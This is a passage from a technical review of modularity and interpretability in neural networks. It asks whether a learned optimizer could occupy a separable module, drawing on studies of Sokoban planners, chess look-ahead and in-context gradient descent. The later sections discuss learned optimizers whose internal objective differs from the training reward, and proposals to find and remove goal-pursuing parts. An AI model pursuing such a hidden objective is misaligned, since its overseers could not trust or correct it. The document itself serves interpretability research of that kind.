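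They decomposed a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. Earlier work had applied the stochastic method to only one layer of GPT-2 small. The decomposition left out the matrices that convert words to activations and back, which hold more than half of the parameters. The other 24 matrices had about 10,000 active subcomponents out of a possible 38,912. On average, the model needed 205 of them, or about 2 per cent, at each position in a text.

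How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on how harshly one tests them:

| Weights in use | Prediction error | Share of original training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

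The model that uses only the important subcomponents predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this better than the 10 per cent recovered by a method that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models may not be directly comparable.

Adversarial removals did much more damage. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, which rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the predictions greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to long searches, but argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

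In the attention layers, the subcomponents also typically span several heads. In one layer, two subcomponents work together to detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". A graph whose smallest parts are whole heads, such as the one Wang built, can't show this kind of division.

A model that uses few subcomponents at a time doesn't necessarily have separate abilities. Two tasks could each need about 200 subcomponents and share most of them. Finding larger parts would require grouping the subcomponents and testing whether the model can still do the tasks that depend on one group when another is disabled. Bushnaq and colleagues devised a way to group them but rarely used it, because most subcomponents were understandable on their own.

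## Whether training for modular weights produces specialized parts

The methods described so far look for parts in networks trained without constraints on how their weights are arranged. Researchers can also force the weights into separate groups and check whether the groups perform different functions. If they reliably did, a low n-cut or a high Q in an ordinary network would be good evidence that its parts are specialized.

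### Two modules with adjustable wiring

Béna and Goodman ran this test on their network with two halves, or modules, each of which saw its own handwritten digit. In their 2021 preprint they found that a moderately high Q can go with almost no specialization. The published version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, appeared in 2025. It uses smaller modules of 25 neurons and replaces two of the three measures of specialization:

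- **Probing:** freeze the network, then train a separate small network to name one of the digits from a single module's activations.
- **Ablation:** train one readout to name the digits from both modules' activations, then silence one module and see which digit the readout gets wrong.
- **Correlation:** hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and see how similar a module's activations remain.

Each measure gives a module one score per digit, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect link. Suppose a probe of the first module correctly identifies the module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 28 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 10 per cent, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, a difference of 0.7. If the second module shows the reverse pattern, its difference, with the digits taken in the same order, is −0.7. The network's specialization is half the distance between the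 two differences, here 0.7. If the two differences were equal, it would be 0.

By all three measures, specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, a level that researchers usually consider very modular. It rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

Part of the reason is that Q changes little over the range of connection counts that matters. Two modules of 25 neurons have 625 possible connections in each direction. About 69 of these remain at Q = 0.4 and about six at Q = 0.49, although the task requires only one bit to pass between the modules. Accuracy also rose with the number of connections, so training favored using all of them.

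### What makes the modules specialize

Béna and Goodman then varied the number of neurons, the number of connections between modules, and how closely the two digits were related. The modules specialized less when the digits were often equal, since knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialized more when each received letters from a different part of the alphabet.

Resource limits also mattered, but which resource had to be scarce depended on the inputs. If each module received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on having few connections that could leak information about the other digit. If both modules received both digits, it depended mainly on module size, and the modules specialized once they were too small for one module to recognize both digits.

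Specialization was also higher when both modules fed one shared output layer than when each had its own output layer and the network used the more confident module's answer. In the second design, one module often produced every answer, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that having one module answer while the other supplies context is arguably also specialization, but their measures can't detect it.

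Finally, specialization changed while the network was running. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. When the researchers added fresh noise to the images at every step, specialization kept falling because each step brought new information to share. In another version, the digits appeared at random times. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialize in it, even the one whose own digit was still missing. Lesioning or probing a module at a single time step could therefore be misleading about what it does.

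These networks are tiny, and Béna and Goodman chose the boundary between the modules in advance. They point out that the networks might contain specialized functions that cross this boundary, which their measures would miss. Their result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that separate wiring is enough to produce specialization.

### Penalizing weights between groups

Researchers can add a term to the training objective to discourage connections rather than delete them. Filan and colleagues added the smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, whose sum sets a lower limit on the n-cut. They also tried a clusterable initialization, which assigns neurons to groups before training and makes the starting weights stronger within groups than between them. Both methods made MLPs more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. But accuracy and the n-cut don't measure whether the groups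 did different things.

Golechha and colleagues used the clusterability fraction C, the share of squared weight inside matched groups. Their objective is

- loss = error − λC

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. They found that it didn't help to begin with groups found by a clustering algorithm, so they divided the neurons of each layer into equal blocks in the order in which they were stored.

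In the small network with four weights of 0.5, C is 0.5. Shrinking the two crossed weights to 0.1 raises C to 0.96. With λ = 20, one of the values they used, this lowers the loss by about 9.2, four times the error of guessing among ten classes. The loss therefore strongly favors separating the groups early, as long as the network can still learn the task.

The penalty separated the groups. In Pythia-70m, two passes of further training with the penalty raised C from 0.60 to 0.98 with two groups and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer trained with the penalty on addition modulo 113 solved the task perfectly with every matrix completely clustered. Its embeddings had much the same pattern as those of an ordinary transformer analyzed earlier. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the same algorithm as the ordinary one, despite its modular weights.

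They also measured circuit size for each class of CIFAR-10 image by removing the weights that didn't contribute to recognizing that class and counting the rest. An ordinary network kept on average 61 per cent more weights than a clustered one. But with four equal groups, the penalty had already pushed the weights in three quarters of a clustered matrix close to zero, because only a quarter of the positions lie inside a group. A fairer comparison would be with a network that had equally few sizeable weights in no particular arrangement.

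### A claim of specialization and its withdrawal

In the second version of *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha and colleagues claimed that the groups also specialized. They measured a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on each class with only one of its four groups active, then with only that group silenced. One group was sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. The group that recognized ships also helped with airplanes and birds, which the researchers suggested was because all three have a pointed front.

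Accuracy on a single class can be misleading in this test. A damaged network that labels every image "deer" gets all the deer right, so a group of neurons that pushes the output towards "deer" whatever the image will look sufficient on its own. Removing that group may also make the rest of the network miss deer. Even if the group does recognize deer, groups from an ordinary network might show the same pattern, so the test needs them as a control.

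Golechha and colleagues withdrew the claim in the third version of their paper, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) summarize the finding in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, writing that the penalty makes fully connected layers modular, but the clusters don't reliably become more specialized than groups in ordinary networks.

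The results for GPT-2 small show that this kind of test is easy to misread. The researchers continued training the model on Wikipedia text with its MLP layers divided into four groups. For each example that the intact model got right, they tested whether each group could also get it right alone, with the other three silenced. All four groups could do so on about 1 per cent of the examples in the modular model, compared with about 30 per cent in a model trained on the same text without the modularity penalty.

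In the main text, they treat the count as the number of groups an example needs, so a low count suggests specialization. An appendix, however, defines it as the number of groups that fail when they work alone. On that definition, a count of one means that each of the other three groups can handle the example alone, which makes them redundant rather than specialized. The groups also divide only the MLP layers, so the attention heads may account for much of the prediction whichever group is active.

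It isn't surprising that C alone fails to produce specialization, because it rewards keeping weights inside groups regardless of what the groups compute. In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered matrix connects two layers of 64 neurons, and the layers before and after it let every group receive information from the whole image and influence every class. Each group could learn its own rough version of the whole task, and the output layer could add the four versions together.

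### Why connection costs might favour modules

Research on evolution offers two reasons why modules might arise without anyone specifying them. In evolutionary simulations, a program repeatedly copies the best networks in a population, with random changes. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that modular networks evolve when the goal keeps switching between problems built from the same sub-problems. A network that solves each sub-problem in a separate part can adapt by changing only how the parts combine. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in 2013 that modular networks also evolve when selection penalizes connections. Brains face a similar pressure, because neurons and their connections take energy and space to build and maintain.

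The plain and mixed two-neuron networks show how a weight penalty can favour separation. They have the same outputs, but the plain one uses four weights of 1 and the mixed one uses eight of about 0.71. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 4 for the plain network and about 5.7 for the mixed one, so it favours the plain one. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is exactly 4 for both, so it favours neither.

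Some methods also penalize long connections more than short ones. One is brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced in 2023 and which gives every neuron a position so that distances can be measured. It also swaps neurons when that shortens the connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to one another. Béna and Goodman point out that modules appear in such networks only with an extra penalty or optimization step.

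Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. They trained networks to control an agent moving through two- and three-dimensional grids, with penalties that favoured sparse and local weights. Separate modules consistently emerged for navigation along different axes. The researchers found these modules by extending the Louvain algorithm with a measure of how well the groups matched correlations in the network. They checked what particular modules did by changing their weights before running the network.

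This is better evidence of specialization than a high Q, because the interventions test function directly. The task also divides cleanly, since an agent that needs to go three squares right and two up can plan each movement mostly independently. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* presents modules as a more scalable unit of explanation than neurons, but its two- and three-dimensional grids don't test whether modules remain easy to interpret when the parts of a task overlap.

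### Sparse weights and five rules

The most detailed evidence that connection costs can produce specialization comes from *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. The researchers trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five rules to the same two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The network produced all five answers at once, each in its own block of outputs. The training objective included an L1 penalty of adjustable strength and did not specify any groups in advance.

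To measure specialization, they estimated how much each weight affected each rule. For each rule, they kept only the quarter of weights in each matrix that had the largest effects. A weight scores 0 if it affects all five rules equally and 1 if it affects only one. A weight that affects two rules equally and the other three not at all scores 0.375. A matrix's score, M, is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting more.

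At the end of training, the median M in the deepest of the three matrices was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 at a penalty strength of 1, 0.883 at 5 and 0.874 at 10. The increase was smaller in the middle matrix, and the first matrix remained weakly specialized. At strength 5, an L2 penalty gave lower scores in the deeper matrices than an L1 penalty, as the penalties on the plain and mixed networks would suggest.

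The researchers propose that early weights compute features that several rules share, while later layers make the rules easier to separate. The design of the task probably also contributes, since each rule has its own outputs and a sparsity penalty encourages each neuron in the last hidden layer to keep connections to only a few of them. If a neuron feeds only one rule, the weights into it can affect only that rule. Specialization would then spread backwards from the separate outputs, which would explain why it is strongest in the deepest matrix.

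M still scores weights one at a time, so the researchers also tested whole sets of weights. They kept only the weights selected for one rule and measured accuracy relative to the full network. The reduced network did well on that rule and worse on the others. This result held for logic rules, pairs of digit images and a small transformer.

How much worse the reduced network did on the other rules depended on how they weighted the rules in training. When they gave one of two rules, ab or a(a + b), five times the usual weight, relative accuracy was about 0.16 to 0.19 higher on that rule than the average on the other four. The gap was much smaller when they emphasized a² or b². For comparison, the gap would be only about 0.5 if the full network were perfect and the reduced one had to guess on the other rules, because a guess about a single binary digit is right half the time.

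As with other weight masks, these tests show that the selected weights can perform the rule, not that the network depends on them. A stronger test would remove the weights for one rule and check that the network can still perform the other four.

The researchers also joined the parts in two new ways to compute the fifth rule, a(a + b). In the first, they used the addition weights to compute a + b, rounded the result to binary digits, and passed it with a to the multiplication weights. In the second, they ran the squaring and multiplication weights in parallel and added the results to get a² + ab. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both methods matched or exceeded the full network on that rule without further training.

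This result is more interesting than accuracy on the original rules because the parts worked on each other's outputs. But the researchers connected the parts and converted the intermediate results into the right format, so the result shows that the parts can be reused, not that the network reuses them when it computes the fifth rule itself. Csordás and colleagues suggested that ordinary networks have difficulty with exactly this step, moving data between parts in a usable form.

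### Making groups compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun leave the weights free and control which neurons the network uses. They divide a layer into modules and keep only one active for each image, the one whose activations have the largest overall size. Training then adds two terms to the usual error:

1. A sharpness term rewards a clear winner for each image. It turns the modules' activation sizes into shares that add up to 1, then lowers the entropy of those shares. For four modules with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17. For four equal shares it is 1.39.
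2. A balance term rewards using all the modules equally often across a batch of images. Without it, a module with a small early advantage would receive more images, learn more from them and win even more often, until the others did nothing.

Neither term uses the image labels. But only the winning module learns from the error on an image, so a module that wins on many dogs gets better at classifying dogs. The researchers tested the method on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, using a convolutional network followed by layers of 512 neurons. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. With more modules, the division became finer but still followed recognizable categories.

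They measured specialization by how much an image's class reveals about which module wins. By this measure, their modules were far more specialized than those of an ordinary network or one trained with Golechha and colleagues' penalty. The comparison favours their method, though, because its two training terms directly reward decisive and varied winners. The match with human categories is more informative, because the training terms don't refer to those categories.

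The specialization is also by type of input, and modules that handle different inputs needn't perform different kinds of computation. One module might recognize dogs by their texture while another uses the same procedure for vehicles. Silencing the active module would disable the layer for that image, but this follows from the layer's design, which activates only one module at a time.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept all the modules active during training and only the winning module active during testing. The modules still responded to different classes, but they had learned to rely on one another and worked poorly alone. A correlation between modules and classes would have made this network look specialized, and the researchers could detect the dependence only by silencing the other modules.

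The method resembles a mixture of experts, a design that many large language models use to increase their capacity without a matching increase in computation. A router sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Rossigneux and Haroun note that separate components in an architecture needn't acquire meaningful roles. A router could divide text by subject, by individual words or in a way that no person would recognize, and still use all the experts. Their experiments involve image classifiers, so they don't show how a router in a language model divides text. Testing this would require comparing the router's choices across kinds of text, then disabling an expert and checking which abilities the model loses.

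### Why the results differ

The studies disagree about whether pressure towards modularity produces specialization, but they applied different kinds of pressure to different tasks:

| Study | Network | Pressure | Where the task divides | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Béna and Goodman | Two recurrent modules, usually 25 neurons each | Few connections between modules | Two digits, with separate or shared inputs | Strong only under severe limits |
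| Golechha and colleagues | Small image classifiers and language models | Penalty on weights between fixed groups | No separate inputs or outputs | No reliable gain |
| Soligo and colleagues | Policies that move through grids | Penalty favouring sparse, local weights | Movement along different axes | A module for each axis |
| *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* | MLP with three layers of 300 neurons | L1 penalty on all weights | Five rules with separate outputs | Strong in the deepest weights |
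| Rossigneux and Haroun | Image classifier with layers of 512 neurons | Competition between modules for each image | Categories of image | Modules favour related classes |

The weight penalties that succeeded were used on tasks that already divide into parts. Horizontal and vertical movement are nearly independent, and the five rules have separate outputs. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 share edges, colours and textures, so it isn't obvious what a group of neurons should specialize in. Rossigneux and Haroun got specialization on a similar task, but their training terms directly reward the network for favouring different modules on different images.

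The kind of pressure also matters. C changes where the weights are but does not limit how many there are inside a group, so each group can keep enough capacity to learn overlapping skills. An L1 penalty applies to every weight, including duplicates. This explanation fits Béna and Goodman's finding that modules with shared inputs specialized only when they were too small to do both tasks.

But an L1 penalty isn't enough by itself. Filan and colleagues' MNIST networks with L1 were no more clusterable than copies of themselves with the weights shuffled. Those networks had one task and one set of outputs, and the researchers measured how the weights were arranged rather than how they affected separate tasks. A network could have weights that each affect only one rule and still be hard to divide into twelve groups.

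The measures also set different standards. M can be high when each weight affects one rule, even if the network has several copies of that rule's computation. The classifiers with competing modules get high scores when different images activate different neurons. Golechha and colleagues' final result depends on a comparison with ordinary networks, which is a demanding test because an ordinary network may already contain groups that favour particular classes.

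The effect of network size is harder to assess. The clearest successes come from small networks, while the language models in these experiments had only the C penalty pushing them toward modularity. They may have failed to specialize because of their size, the penalty or the lack of clearly separate tasks. Training the five-rule network with the C penalty in place of L1 and measuring M could help separate these explanations. If M stayed low, that would be evidence against the idea that separate outputs alone produce specialization.

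## What the findings imply for where a learned optimizer could sit

The methods for finding modules would help someone locate a learned optimizer only if it occupied a separable part of the network. That would require three things:

1. Some part of the network does the searching. It represents possible actions or outputs, evaluates them, and picks between them on the basis of that evaluation.
2. The part receives what the search needs from the rest of the network, such as the position of the pieces in a game.
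3. The part affects the output through a limited interface, so that researchers could cut or change it without disturbing much else.

Each requirement calls for a different measurement. To show that a part searches, researchers need to train probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations, and intervene on what the probes find, because the weights alone aren't enough evidence. To show that the part receives and uses information about the input, researchers can copy in activations from a run on a different input and see whether the output changes.

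The n-cut is an imperfect measure of the interface because it counts connections into a group as well as out of it. A planner that reads an entire game board could therefore have a poor n-cut even if it controlled the output through only a few connections. The strongest evidence would be a double dissociation between search and the network's other abilities.

### Would search form a distinct component?

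Some researchers expect that a learned optimizer would sit in a distinct module. Search is useful for many tasks, so training might build one general search procedure and reuse it. Brains and other systems that improve through many small changes often have modules. And if two parts of a network specialize, they have to exchange information in some consistent format, which would give researchers a natural place to intervene. One proposal is to find the parts responsible for pursuing goals, set their weights to zero, and retrain the network to recover any useful skills it lost. This would work only if retraining didn't rebuild the removed parts.

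*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, argues against expecting a module clearly distinct from the rest, at least in transformers and convolutional networks. It compares these networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics that years of deliberate calculation have shaped, but doesn't carry out a full search in that second. The post gives several reasons to expect networks to work similarly:

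- **Limited depth:** a network with n layers can do only a fixed number of steps. If it spent them on n steps of tree search, it would probably do worse than a network that used heuristics.
- **No repetition:** within one pass, these networks can't apply the same weights again and again, as a search algorithm does. They would need a similar copy of the procedure in many layers, which wastes space.
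- **Superposition:** a layer can do many things at once, so training should favour compressed heuristics that combine several steps.
- **Little need:** for most tasks, complicated heuristics probably approximate a bounded search well enough.

The post is compatible with networks doing something like optimization. Attention can narrow many options to a few, MLP layers can process those, and the residual stream can carry the results forward. Parts of a search might therefore appear throughout the network, mixed with heuristics.

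The post also makes testable predictions. It predicts that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, won't learn either of the standard exact algorithms. It also predicts that GPT-3 would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although the same search algorithm could play both.

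One reader objected that if superposition lets a layer do so much at once, the layer also has room for its own copy of a general search step, especially if that step reduces errors on many tasks. The same reader expected a network with more layers than the maximum weight to learn an exact knapsack algorithm. Another expected networks to have general problem-solving circuits that many of their parts use, but not tree search. In reply, the post's defenders were unsure whether repeated copies would use space efficiently, and said that finding an exact knapsack algorithm would change their view considerably.

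Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on reuse. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned the same addition twice, which fits the post's account, but Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks used one ring attractor for several tasks. The post makes an exception for architectures with more recurrence, because they can repeat a step without storing a new copy of it.

### Three possible layouts

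A simple search shows how the same procedure could occupy a network in different ways. Suppose a network must find the highest of four scores. It can compare two scores with a single ReLU neuron, since the larger of s₁ and s₂ is s₁ + ReLU(s₂ − s₁). Two rounds of comparisons are enough. With scores of 3, 5, 4 and 1, the first round leaves 5 and 4, and the second leaves 5.

A dedicated group of neurons might do all of this and nothing else. Alternatively, the scores might lie along directions that mix many neurons, which also serve other tasks. Or each round might take place in a different layer, alongside unrelated work. A real network could combine these layouts, but they call for different tests:

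| Layout | Tests that could detect it | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Compact group of neurons | Partitions of the weights, if few connections cross the boundary; lesions of groups; weight masks | Lesions of single neurons, if the others compensate |
| Subspace spread across all neurons | A trained rotation or linear map, followed by ablation; probes, followed by interventions | Partitions that assign each neuron to one group; lesions of neurons, which would damage everything that shares them |
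| Procedure spread across layers | Following probes and interventions from layer to layer; masks over the whole network | Partitions of a single layer; lesions of one layer, if later layers repeat its work |

Saha and colleagues' subspace tests require researchers to name two functions in advance. To apply the tests to an optimizer, researchers would need some tasks that require search and others that don't, but they rarely know which tasks a network solves by searching.

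Looking for compact groups without first naming a function also has limits. The method behind the 10.3 per cent result in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would miss a learned optimizer whose search used several positions in the text.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

The most detailed evidence of planning in a trained network comes from Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies have three recurrent layers, which run three times before every move. They learned from rewards alone, without a model of the game or a built-in planning algorithm.

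Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For every square of the board, they trained probes to predict whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, and whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Together, these predictions map the agent's intended route.

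The probes worked about equally well in all three layers, and much better than probes that were given only the board. Each probe needed little more than the activations at its own square. The network therefore represented each part of the plan at the corresponding square, but across all three layers.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They then added the directions found by the probes to the activations, marking the short route as unused and pointing the agent or the box towards the long one. The table shows how often the network took the long route:

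| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate. Networks of this design sometimes pace before acting, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) links this to the benefit they get from extra thinking time.

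Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in individual channels without using probes. They manually inspected all 96 channels of another network of this design and labelled 59 of them "path channels". When one of these is highly active at a square, the network tends to move the agent or push a box from that square in a particular direction.

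They also traced how the weights between path channels build a plan:

1. Weights from the input activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend these short segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it.
4. If two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

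Using this understanding, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Erasing the path channels' stored activations before each new calculation cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent. The path channels clearly matter more, but they make up most of the network's channels. The experiment also erased only their memory and let them recompute their activations from the current board, so it shows that the network needs its stored plans but not how it would perform without the planner.

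The interface to behaviour is much narrower. Four channels pass the next move to the final layers, and editing them made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 99.7 per cent of trials. They could therefore control this network's moves through these channels without isolating the planner. But the channels carry the next move whether or not planning produced it, so cutting them wouldn't selectively remove planning.

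Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic learned optimizers exist. They point to the path channels as evidence of an internal objective, because these channels resemble a value function, carrying positive signals from targets and negative signals from obstacles. This objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, but the strength of a path's activation doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

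This is strong evidence that a network can learn a planning procedure, although whether path activations count as an objective depends on how broadly one defines the term. It is weaker evidence about separability, because the network only plays Sokoban and so has no unrelated abilities that could survive a lesion. These networks are recurrent, so they fall under the exception in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, which is harder to reconcile with the post because a ResNet has no recurrence.

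### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search. The researchers studied only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 360 attention heads that chooses a move in a single pass. The network stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected the stronger network's choice but barely affected the weaker one's. They then copied activations from the stronger network's run on the changed board into its run on the original, one square and layer at a time.

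The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing that square's activations in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent would. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of an untrained network.

One attention head in layer 12 carried part of the information back to the first move. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries per position, each controlling how much information one square receives from another. Zeroing only the entry between the two landing squares often did more damage than zeroing all the others. In over 10 per cent of puzzles, zeroing that one entry reduced the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50 to 18 per cent would.

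The rest of the computation was less compact. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. Blocking the relevant piece's heads from reading the future landing square often had a large effect, while blocking heads for other pieces had little. But these heads probably also serve simpler purposes, so disabling them entirely would damage more than look-ahead. Because the researchers chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games.

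Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, which is closer to what people usually mean by search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that had two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the later landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it were comparing them. He also found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves.

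Cruz's results give some support to both sides of the argument about modules. The head in layer 12 did a similar job for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a reusable procedure. But it mattered most when checkmate was near, while another head in the same layer mattered more when it wasn't. In two common kinds of puzzle, replacing any single head had little effect. Cruz says he can't determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching, and that his methods may miss effects spread over many parts.

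Even a working search may not determine what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the same network would choose at each layer if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. These puzzles showed much the same evidence of look-ahead as solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

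The later layers seemed to favour safer play, and many of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece. To test this, the researchers found a direction in the activations that increased the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way in layer 13. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions in one set of puzzles. In a more general set, the modified network solved 519 puzzles that the original had not, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

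Researchers who found a search component and tested it only by watching the network's output could wrongly conclude that it wasn't working. They could also change the network's behaviour substantially without changing the search.

### Optimization steps in transformer layers

A second line of research studies transformers that seem to fit a small model to examples in their input. Given a few pairs of x and y, the transformer has to predict y for a new x. It could do this by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error.

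Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model is y = wx, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 times the sum of each x multiplied by its error:

- w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

The prediction for x = 3 is therefore 3, although the right answer is 6. For any new x, the prediction is 0.1 × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx), which a simplified attention layer can compute. The layer multiplies the new input by each earlier input to get a weight, then takes the weighted sum of the earlier answers. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows that one such layer can perform one step of gradient descent, and that training networks built from these layers produces weights that match this construction.

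If every layer performs a step on the remaining errors, w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Skipping any one of the three layers worsens the final prediction to 4.5, but the other two layers still optimize. The optimizer is spread across the layers, so lesioning them one at a time would show a modest loss each time and could easily suggest that none was important. It would be better to check whether the intermediate results approach the answer as they would under the algorithm.

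*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to next-token prediction, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from those before it. It hypothesizes that this training produces a gradient-based optimizer that fits a temporary model to the sequence, and shows mathematically that simplified transformers can implement such an optimizer.

The learned algorithm can also differ from the one that generated the training signal. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer trained to imitate ordinary gradient descent on a classification problem. The trained model instead performs a step of normalized gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient. Researchers looking only for ordinary gradient descent would therefore have missed the algorithm the model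 learned.

These results count against the claim that repeating a step in several layers is too wasteful for training to discover, at least for simple problems in simplified networks. They are less informative about agents, because the internal objective is to fit the examples, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this doesn't amount to agentic behaviour.

Language models can also get around the depth limit by writing out their reasoning. A transformer applies all its layers for each new token, so it can use the text as memory and continue a search for much longer than one pass allows. Part of the optimizer's state would then be in the text rather than in the activations, so a partition of the network's neurons would not include that part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a substantial gap remains between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small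 and explaining planning or deception in the most capable systems.

### What modularity scores can't establish

Finding a module doesn't show that it is an optimizer. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, but there is no sign that they compare alternatives. Disabling a module can also stop a search even if the module doesn't do the searching. In the Sokoban network, eight channels mainly represent the locations of targets, boxes and the agent. Planning may fail without that information, just as it would if the network couldn't see the board.

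To show that a module is an optimizer, researchers have to show that it represents alternatives and evaluates them, and that changing the evaluation changes the choice. Improvement with extra computation, as in Sokoban, is also evidence, but other iterative procedures can improve with time too.

A low modularity score doesn't rule out an optimizer either. The whole network might be an optimizer, with no internal boundary to find. An optimizer's steps might also be spread over many layers or share neurons with other computations. And a search might be causally separable even if its weights are densely connected to the rest of the network, because functional divisions don't always match structural ones.

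A score for the whole network can even hide a compact, well-separated group. Suppose a network has twelve groups, eleven of which each send 80 per cent of their connection weight to other groups, while the twelfth sends only 10 per cent. The n-cut is 11 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 8.9, the same as if all twelve sent out about 74 per cent. Filan and colleagues' pruned MNIST networks averaged 8.88 without regularization, so a score in that range is compatible with one clearly separable group alongside eleven that aren't. Researchers would have to examine each group separately to find it, and then test what it does.
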